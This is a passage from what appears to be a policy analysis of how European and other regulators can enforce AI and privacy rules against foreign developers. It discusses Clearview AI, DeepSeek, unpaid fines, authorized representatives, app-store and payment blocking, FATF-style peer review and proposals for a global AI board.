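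The wording of Article 92 makes random checks difficult. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the documents insufficient, and a well-written false declaration looks sufficient. The office can investigate systemic risks without meeting that condition, but it still has to give reasons for each request. Lawmakers could solve this by letting the office run a set number of evaluations each year without grounds for suspicion, as tax authorities do with random audits.

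Developers have two reasonable objections, the first being that regulators leak information. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that hackers had broken into its systems, and documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine later appeared online. An agency with files on every frontier developer would attract more capable attackers. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. When assessing the experts' independence, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These rules reduce the risk from careless or conflicted experts but do little to protect against a foreign intelligence service.

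The second concerns the access itself. An account in Brussels with an employee's privileges gives an attacker another way to reach the weights, and a developer that has switched off its logs may not notice that someone has stolen the evaluator's password. The regulation allows the developer to switch off logs only to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A sensible compromise would be to keep the logs running but encrypt them. The AI Office would hold the key and agree to open the logs if the developer detected an intrusion.

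Neither objection applies to every kind of check. The AI Office can repeat a safety test without a copy of the weights, because the model can stay on the developer's servers. A data center can confirm a computing bill without revealing anything about how the model works. The AI Office should ask for the weights only when no other access would answer its question. It should then examine them where they are already stored, which requires the consent of the country where the servers are located.

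## Penalizing a developer that has no office in the country

Suppose a developer with no office in Europe answers the AI Office's questions, and the answers prove that it skipped its safety tests. The Commission can fine the developer, but if it has no assets in Europe to seize, the Commission would have to ask a court in the developer's own country to enforce the fine, and that court would almost certainly refuse.

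### Why courts do not collect another country's fines

New York courts will usually enforce a Dutch judgment ordering one company to pay another for breach of contract. But American and English courts have long refused to enforce another state's criminal penalties, taxes and similar public claims. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether a payment punishes a wrong against the public or compensates a person who was harmed. Under that test, a GDPR fine counts as punishment because it goes to the treasury. New York's statute on foreign money judgments also explicitly excludes fines and penalties.

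Treaties rarely help. The 2019 Hague convention, the main general treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, covers civil and commercial matters but not administrative ones. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

A New York court has good reason to refuse to collect foreign fines, because if it collected Dutch ones, it would have to explain why it would not collect Russian ones. By October 2024, the penalties Russian courts had imposed on Google for blocking Russian broadcasters on YouTube had reportedly grown to 2 undecillion rubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros.

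### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of pictures of faces from the internet, and police forces pay to match photographs against them. It has no office in Europe, and it told the Dutch regulator that it serves only intelligence and investigative agencies outside the EU, according to Fortune (2024). European regulators have applied the GDPR to it anyway. Because it has no EU office, it has no lead authority, and each national regulator can fine it only on behalf of people in that regulator's country, according to heise's *Clearview*.

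| Country | Decision | Penalty | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| **United Kingdom** | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| **Greece** | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| **France** | October 2022 | €20 million, and a further €5.2 million in 2023 | Unpaid |
| **Netherlands** | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued | Final and unpaid |

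PPC Land puts Clearview's fines in Europe at about 100 million euros. In October 2025 noyb said that Clearview had not paid its fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview did not object to the Dutch fine and so lost the right to appeal, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable" in a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The decision probably is unenforceable in New York's courts.

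Clearview has challenged the British fine, and the dispute so far has been about whether Britain had the power to impose it. According to 11KBW (2025), a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case, a first-instance tribunal found in October 2023 that Clearview's activities fell within the GDPR's territorial scope but outside its material scope (the kinds of activity it regulates), because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies.

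The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK, and that working for foreign agencies does not take a company outside British law, according to the British regulator's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview then got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

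One of the three grounds of appeal could matter to AI developers that sell to foreign armies or police forces. Clearview argues that the UK's version of the GDPR doesn't cover work it does as part of a service to foreign states. Privacy International, a charity that intervened on the regulator's side, replies that only states themselves can claim that kind of protection (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

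Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is surprising, because the company appears to have ignored similar orders from Italy and France. It may expect British rulings to influence courts in Canada and Australia, where regulators have also acted against it. Even if the British regulator wins, the lower tribunal still has to rule on the merits, and the regulator would then have to collect from a company in New York.

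European authorities and campaigners have also pursued Clearview's managers. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold them personally liable. According to Biometric Update, the regulator's chairman argued that directors are already liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. The likely target was the chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, who stepped down a few months later.

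In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. noyb says executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe. The Austrian offense carries up to a year in prison, which is enough for a European arrest warrant. It is not enough for extradition from the United States, because the US-Austria extradition treaty requires a maximum sentence of more than a year. Neither attempt is publicly known to have led to a charge or a payment.

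People in Illinois had more success against Clearview in an American court. The state's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue, and Clearview settled a class action by giving the plaintiffs a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. Settling in shares suggests that Clearview had little cash, so European regulators might not have recovered 100 million euros even with a New York court's help.

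### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a closer precedent for frontier AI than Clearview because it develops general-purpose models and offers a chatbot to the public. The Hangzhou company became famous in January 2025 when it released its R1 model. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how regulators responded.

On January 28, 2025, Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website and that registered users still had access. In *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory." On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.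 The ban was still in force a year later.

DeepSeek conceded much more to South Korea. It admitted to the privacy regulator that it had not taken Korean law into account, and on February 15 it suspended new downloads at the regulator's request. Over the next two months it added an age check, let users keep their prompts out of training, and stopped sending prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary. New downloads resumed on April 28.

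Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated because the Korean regulator had a reputation for severity, having once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think South Korea may have mattered more to the company than any single European country, but this is a guess, since DeepSeek has not explained its choice.

DeepSeek ignored a request from Berlin's data protection commissioner to remove its app or comply with the GDPR. In June 2025 the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Anyone can file such a notice, and the platform decides what to do about it. Apple and Google left the app up.

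Many governments, including those of Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and several American states, banned DeepSeek from their own devices. Telstra in Australia, Toyota in Japan and Samsung in South Korea also restricted their employees' use of it.

A year later, few people in North America and Europe were using DeepSeek, but researchers at Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. Worldwide downloads of its models rose 960 percent in the nine months after R1, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Regulators were probably only partly responsible for the low Western share, because Americans and Europeans had plenty of other chatbots.

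The Italian order limited only what DeepSeek's companies did with Italian users' data, so it did not cover the published weights. A European company could run DeepSeek's model on its own servers without sending anything to China, which would remove the main objection of the Italian and German regulators.

### What an authorized representative can and cannot do

A foreign company that targets or monitors people in the EU must appoint a representative there under Article 27 of the GDPR. The representative receives letters from regulators and requests from individuals, and keeps a record of what the company does with personal data. Small-scale, occasional processing is mostly exempt.

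DeepSeek had no representative when it launched. On May 21, 2025 the Greek regulator ordered it to appoint one, and within a week the company had named Prighter, a Vienna firm that does this work for many clients. Christakis and Raj take this as evidence that regulators get faster results by enforcing simple duties that a company has either met or not. But Italy gave Clearview a similar order in 2022, and the keywords in the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* suggest that the lack of a representative was an issue again in the Dutch case two years later.

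A regulator cannot fine a foreign company's appointed representative for the company's violations. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the representative is liable only for its own duties, which are keeping records and answering the regulator. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court also refused to hold a representative responsible for the foreign company's breaches. A regulator therefore could not collect a fine against DeepSeek from its representative, Prighter, and DeepSeek need not keep any money in Vienna, where Prighter is based.

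Article 54 of the AI Act gives representatives of foreign model providers more to do. Before the model reaches the EU market, the provider must give its representative a written mandate to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market;
- give the AI Office the information it asks for and cooperate with it;
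- end the mandate if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why.

The last duty could make the representative a useful source of warnings, although the representative depends on the provider for its fees and information. The Act sets fines for representatives of companies that make high-risk systems but not for representatives of model providers, so from a model provider's representative the AI Office gets only an address, a set of documents and perhaps a warning.

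Lawmakers could make a foreign developer's representative liable too. Under EU law on medical devices, a foreign manufacturer's representative is liable for defective devices alongside the manufacturer if the manufacturer has broken its duties. A representative facing that liability would inspect its clients, charge them according to the risk and turn away the worst ones. Some honest small developers might then be unable to find a representative at any price. Requiring a deposit would be simpler, and would work like the bonds that American customs requires from importers. The Commission could collect fines from the deposit without going to a foreign court, but a deposit large enough to cover the maximum fine would keep many small firms out of Europe.

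### Penalties under the AI Act and SB 53

The AI Act's maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models, obstructs an evaluation or disobeys an order.

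The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that, the maximum fine stays at 15 million euros, more than a startup with a turnover of 10 million would earn in a year. On paper, the fixed amount is harshest for small firms, which are the least likely to have assets in Europe.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Even the smallest of these developers would face a maximum roughly fifteen times as high under the AI Act. The gap widens as revenue rises, because SB 53's limit is fixed. California has less trouble collecting from most frontier developers because they have offices there. It could have difficulty collecting from a developer based elsewhere in the United States, because the Supreme Court has never required states to enforce one another's penal judgments.

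Even a developer with a European office may take years to pay. Irish fines under the GDPR become payable only after a court confirms them, according to The Irish Times. The Commission can collect its fines more easily, because the EU treaties make them directly enforceable in every member state. Bailiffs can act once the national authorities have checked that the decision imposing the fine is genuine, though a company that appeals can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying.

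A higher maximum fine does not solve the problem. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as one of nine prohibited practices. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, far above the AI Act's limit for model providers. But Clearview could argue that the ban does not apply to it, because it does not sell or use its system in the EU. New York courts would also be no more willing to enforce this fine than the others.

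### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, a restriction might bar new customers, and a withdrawal would end European access. A recall would mean getting back copies that customers already hold, which is impossible if the weights were publicly downloadable.

These orders do not require a foreign court to collect money, but they are still addressed to the provider. If Marram, the invented developer, ignored one from its office in country A, Europeans could still use its servers. Article 93 does not mention app stores or internet providers.

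The AI Office has a stronger tool against chatbots and other AI systems that developers build on their own models. For these systems it has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe toys from shops. When nothing else would stop a serious risk, such an authority can order an online seller to take down an offer and, if that fails, order internet companies to restrict access to it. This power is untested against frontier developers.

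### Acting against the companies around the developer

A regulator that cannot reach a developer may still be able to reach a local company that pays the developer or sells, hosts or uses its products. The table ranks seven measures, starting with those that need the least evidence and legal power and do the least damage.

| Measure | What it needs | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Procurement ban** | A government decision about its own purchases and devices | Officials lose a tool, perhaps on thin evidence |
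| **2. Action against business customers** | A law that makes the customer responsible for what it uses | Customers have to switch suppliers |
| **3. App store removal** | A binding order, or a developer or store that agrees | New users lose the app; the website still works |
| **4. Payment blocking** | A legal order, and a service that charges money | Paying customers lose access they may depend on |
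| **5. Cutting off cloud hosting** | A host with an office in the country, and evidence of serious harm | Users in other countries can lose the service too |
| **6. Personal liability** | Proof that a named manager knew and could have acted | Careful managers may avoid the country as well |
| **7. Network blocking** | An order to every internet provider | Unrelated websites, and public trust |

After the state's own purchases, a developer's business customers are often the best target for enforcement. The Dutch regulator could not make Clearview pay, but it declared the use of Clearview by Dutch organizations illegal. Sweden had already shown in 2021 that such a rule can be enforced against an organization with a local address and a budget, when its regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about 250,000 euros, for using Clearview. A company that builds a high-risk system on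 a foreign frontier model will have its own duties under the AI Act from December 2027 at the earliest, and it will not be able to meet them if the model's developer gives it no documentation.

Blocking downloads through app stores worked in South Korea, where DeepSeek agreed to suspend them, but failed in Berlin, where neither DeepSeek nor the stores agreed. Christakis and Raj worry that notices like Berlin's leave Apple and Google to judge a complicated dispute. Berlin's legal case was also debatable because it relied on the rules for data transfers. DeepSeek's users provide their own data, so there may be no transfer, just as there is none when a shopper orders a dress directly from a foreign retailer. A binding order, with reasons that a court can review, would be fairer to everyone, including the stores.

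American law has required banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites since 2006. But in 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks without waiting for a court order, which showed how easily governments and companies could use the same method against a publisher. Payment blocking also does nothing against a free chatbot such as DeepSeek's.

A cloud host can stop a hosted model completely, and most large cloud companies have European offices. But servers in country C may also serve hospitals in country A, whose government never agreed to the shutdown order. A regulator could ask the host to block only requests from Europe, which most hosts can do, and reserve a full shutdown for a model being used to cause serious harm.

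Network blocking comes last because it is crude. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football broadcasts mistakenly blocked part of Google Drive. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. The blocking equipment also stays in place, and a later government could use it to block anything it dislikes.

### Deciding what to do, with and without local sales

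Suppose Marram had not yet opened its Lisbon subsidiary and sold its model to a few European firms for 6 million euros a year. Its worldwide turnover is 300 million, so the maximum fine is 15 million. If customers pay a month after they receive an invoice, they owe Marram about half a million euros at any moment, and that debt is probably all a bailiff could seize. The AI Office could proceed as follows:

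1. Order one specific thing with a short deadline, such as appointing a representative or sending the missing test results. If Marram complies, the AI Office can negotiate over the rest.
2. If it does not, publish a decision that finds the violation and imposes a fine. This gives customers and app stores an official finding to act on. The unpaid fine would also discourage Marram from opening a European office, so it should be proportionate.
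3. Tell Marram's business customers that its violation may leave them unable to meet legal duties of their own, and ask governments to stop buying the model.
4. If consumers use the model through an app, seek a binding order to remove it from the app stores.
5. Go to the cloud host only if the model is causing serious harm. Block the website only if the host will not act, with a judge's approval and an end date.

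Now suppose Marram still has no office but sells the model in Europe for 1.2 billion euros a year, out of a worldwide turnover of 4 billion. The maximum fine rises to 120 million, and customers owe Marram about 100 million at any moment. Some of that money may be with Apple, whose Irish company handles European app sales and pays developers weeks later. The sales themselves give the Commission something to collect from, so it can rely on the developer's wish to keep them:

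1. Announce a date after which Marram may not accept new European customers unless it has done the tests. Existing customers keep their access, as Mastercard's did in India.
2. Impose the fine if the date passes, and have national bailiffs collect it from what customers and app stores owe. Marram could start demanding payment in advance, but large customers would resist.
3. Withdraw the model if Marram still refuses, and give hospitals and other dependent users a few months to replace it.

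If Marram skipped tests for a danger that could kill people, the Commission should block access first and argue about the fine afterwards.

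## Coordinating enforcement between countries

A country that blocks a dangerous model protects only the people who would have used it there. If the EU shut out the hypothetical developer Marram, criminals elsewhere could still use Marram's model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and Marram could keep training a more capable successor in country B. To stop either, the EU would need help from country A, country B or the countries where Marram still has customers.

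The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists problems that are hard for countries to solve separately. Companies can relocate to avoid strict rules, some governments have far less capacity to supervise AI than others, and incompatible standards can make safety measures less effective. Governments may also hesitate to slow their own developers if they think rival countries will not do the same.

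Coordination also has drawbacks. Governments give up some sovereignty, negotiations are slow, and fewer countries try out different rules. The last drawback is easy to underrate. A treaty written in 2024 would probably have fixed a threshold for training computation, but developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers. This is a reason to cooperate on evidence and enforcement before trying to agree on identical rules.

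### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Governments that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. Governments can apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies' use of AI in some other way. The treaty does not cover national defense, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

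The parties check one another. Each must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations but cannot fine a country or order a developer to do anything.

The first ten signatories of the Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, according to Eunews (2024). CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* reported 18 signatories by December 2025. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to at least 21. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list China.

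BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this counts only toward the five because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified, according to the Dutch list. Even once in force, the treaty would not give the AI Office a way to get a test record from San Francisco.

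### Voluntary certification for privacy

Companies can choose whether to join the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, which grew out of a scheme that the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) endorsed in 2011. In 2022, the United States, Canada, Japan and four other Asian members of APEC set up a separate forum to open the scheme to the rest of the world. Companies have been able to get global certificates since June 2025.

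A government that joins must have a privacy regulator able to enforce the program's rules. It then nominates "accountability agents", which are often private firms. An agent checks a company's answers to about 50 questions on how it handles personal data, then rechecks them every year. The agent can suspend a company that falls short, and the company's home regulator can penalize it for breaking its commitments.

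By 2025 only about 100 companies had certificates under APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, compared with the more than 3,700 organizations that later belonged to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The FTC, which enforces the rules in the United States, brought its first cases in 2016 and 2017 against four companies that claimed certificates they did not have. The EU has also refused to rely on the system. Its adequacy decision for Japan does not let Japanese companies pass European data on to a third country merely because the recipient has an APEC certificate.

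Companies usually pay the firms that check them, which gives those firms a reason to be lenient. TRUSTe became the first American accountability agent in 2013. A year later it settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks of websites displaying its older privacy seal.

A similar certificate for frontier AI might help careful developers sell to cautious customers abroad. Careless developers would not apply for one, so it would do little about them. Governments could make the certificate a condition of sale, but then they would have to supervise the certifiers closely.

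### Peer review and listing in banking

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on governments instead of companies. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations, although these are not a treaty. Officials from other countries review each jurisdiction and give separate ratings to its laws and to how well they work.

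A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and the country must agree to a plan to fix specific weaknesses. The FATF asks governments to impose countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

Banks do much of the enforcement. They run extra checks on customers in listed countries, or drop them, because mistakes there could bring heavy fines at home. In 2021 the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flowing into a developing or emerging economy by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

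Listing gets countries to pass laws. The FATF has publicly listed more than 100 countries since 2007, and more than 80 have made the required reforms and come off the lists. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. There is much less evidence that money laundering fell. In 2011, 22 years after the FATF was founded, the United Nations estimated that authorities seized only about 0.2 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

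### Joint testing by AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore first tested one of Meta's open-weight Llama models to see whether they would get the same results. Small differences in method changed the scores. A later exercise used more than 6,000 prompts to test two models in ten languages. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The British and American institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024.

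Developers took part voluntarily, and the network cannot penalize anyone. No joint test is publicly known to have stopped a release. The main benefit so far is better test methods, which would matter in court. If the AI Office and the British institute got different scores for the same model, Marram's lawyers could cite the more favorable one.

China is not in the network, though Chinese institutions are developing their own tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that all countries can benefit from cooperating on verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, because no country gains when an AI incident occurs or a criminal gets help from a model. Rivals could still refuse to share a dangerous test, since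 its questions may show an attacker what to look for.

### How peer review might work for frontier AI

The proposal for certifying countries already borrows from the FATF. A more modest scheme could start without a ban on uncertified countries' products:

1. A group of countries with large AI markets or data centers agrees on a short standard. Each country's regulator must be able to obtain safety tests, learn of serious incidents, stop a dangerous model and answer foreign regulators' requests.
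2. They agree on how to classify incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests a shared risk classification like the international scale for nuclear accidents, as well as regular reviews of the standards.
3. Officials and technical experts from other members visit country B. They read its laws and then examine a few real cases, such as how the regulator responded when a developer reported a stolen password.
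4. The members publish separate ratings for B's laws and for its enforcement. B can reply but has no vote.
5. If B has a good statute but has never asked a developer for a test record, it gets a year and a list of things to fix.
6. If B does not fix them, the members list it. Their regulators then repeat all the safety tests on models trained in B at the developer's expense, and cloud companies make extra checks on customers there.
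7. After B has made the changes, reviewers return to confirm them and the members remove it from the list.

Listing would make B less attractive to a developer avoiding the rules. In the earlier calculation, the large firm could spend 10 million euros on a lawful move and avoid 40 million in compliance costs. If the extra checks on models from B cost more than 30 million, the move would no longer save money.

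### Where the comparison with banking breaks

Almost every country has banks, and almost every bank needs accounts with banks in New York, London or Frankfurt. A listed country therefore usually needs the FATF's members more than they need it. For frontier AI, the members would be the more dependent side. American developers produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the members listed the United States, their own hospitals and companies would bear much of the cost of the extra checks.

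The FATF's experience with the United States is not encouraging. Its 2016 review gave the country the lowest rating for finding out who really owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, and the FATF raised the rating in March 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the reporting requirement. The FATF never put the United States on its grey list.

The United States and China both accept FATF reviews, so neither refuses foreign inspection on principle. But a review of banking supervision covers hundreds of banks and reveals little about any one of them. Each country has only a handful of frontier developers, so reviewing its AI supervision would come close to reviewing those companies. The most useful evidence would include test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which governments may classify. Reviewers would also struggle to decide which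 American rules to assess, because federal agencies are trying to override state laws.

Peer review would therefore work better for countries that host data centers than for the two countries where most frontier developers are based. A small state that wants foreign investment has a lot to lose from being listed. Developers looking for weak supervision would have fewer places to train, although their home governments could still protect them.

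Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University thinks a single global AI regulator is unlikely because governments see AI as central to their sovereignty. He proposes that they recognize one another's core safety standards and require developers to keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they train, test and monitor each model. He cites the Basel Accords, which partly aligned banking rules, as a precedent. But those accords also depend on voluntary compliance. In 2014 the committee behind them rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, but could not impose a penalty.

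### Proposals for a global agreement in late 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's security incidents brought new support in September for the idea of an international body. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. The same day, President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, which was also due to hear from major AI companies.

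| Effort | Where governments are discussing it | What it would commit them to |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint statement of 20 countries** | UN | To "explore" an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when models cross capability thresholds |
| **Technology Stability Board** | G7 and G20 | Evaluation of models before release; the legal duties are undecided |
| **EU push for a global pact** | G7, G20 and UN | Undecided; the EU's stated worry is models released without enough safety testing |

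Canada's proposal is the most specific. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modeling it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis.

An AI body modeled on the Financial Stability Board would bind governments very loosely. The Board's charter creates no legal obligations, though its members promise to follow international standards and accept peer reviews. When it published a list of uncooperative jurisdictions in 2011, it named only Libya and Venezuela. It leaves national supervisors to examine individual banks. An AI board that evaluated models itself would need testers and access to unreleased models, so it would be more like a safety institute with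 international staff.

The Financial Stability Board has already taken an interest in AI. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged the G20 to support safe model release (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He warned that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

Canada has been more hesitant about leading the effort. Asked in September whether it was leading, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). Carney raised AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on November 17. The Canadian account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi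 Jinping Talks* (2026)). The next day Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). On December 3 Solomon was still saying that governments needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026)).

The EU renewed its own push after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hoped a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but expected it to take time. The nonprofits that asked EU leaders to verify developers' declarations also want the EU to support Canada's board.

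The election changes less than EU officials might hope. The president still negotiates international agreements, and a treaty needs approval from two thirds of the Senate. The United States also chairs the G20 in 2026 and the G7 in 2027, which gives its government considerable control over the agenda in two of the three forums where the EU is pursuing a pact. Trump seems to object more to foreign control than to testing, since he ordered federal reviews of powerful models in June. An agreement under which each government tests its own developers' models and shares the results might therefore have a better chance than a global regulator.

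### Trade threats and enforcement

A government that enforces its digital rules against American companies also has to consider trade. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. The EU exported about 530 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff on them would amount to about 5 billion euros. That is roughly nine times the maximum AI Act fine for the large hypothetical firm, though American buyers would pay part of the tariff.

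Canada is the clearest case of a threat working. On June 27, 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with the country because of its digital services tax, whose first payment would have cost American technology companies about $2 billion. Canada dropped the tax two days later, hours before the payment was due. But a government can give up a tax more easily than a safety rule.

The evidence from the EU is mixed. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly postponed a fine against Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner raised concerns. It imposed the 2.95 billion euro fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, and four campaigners from entering the country. The Commission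 still fined Google again in July 2026.

The EU's AI rules have also come under American pressure. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code anyway, and both the duties for these models and the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on schedule. However, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. American officials had pressed for looser digital rules, but so had dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, and the technical standards were late. No one can tell how much the American pressure contributed to the delay.

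These cases suggest that threats can delay or soften a decision but have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its rules. Threats may also discourage some investigations, but nobody can count these because they never become public. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, if the Commission opens them, would be the first real test of whether it enforces its rules on frontier AI despite threats.

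Since December 2023, the EU has had a law that lets it answer economic coercion with tariffs or limits on access to its market. It did not use that law in any of these disputes, probably because retaliation would also hurt European companies. Acting with other countries might hurt them less. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU could share the evidence on a dangerous model and restrict it on the same day. Washington could still threaten all four, but it would have to accept a larger trade dispute, and a concession from Brussels alone would not restore the developer's sales in the other three markets.
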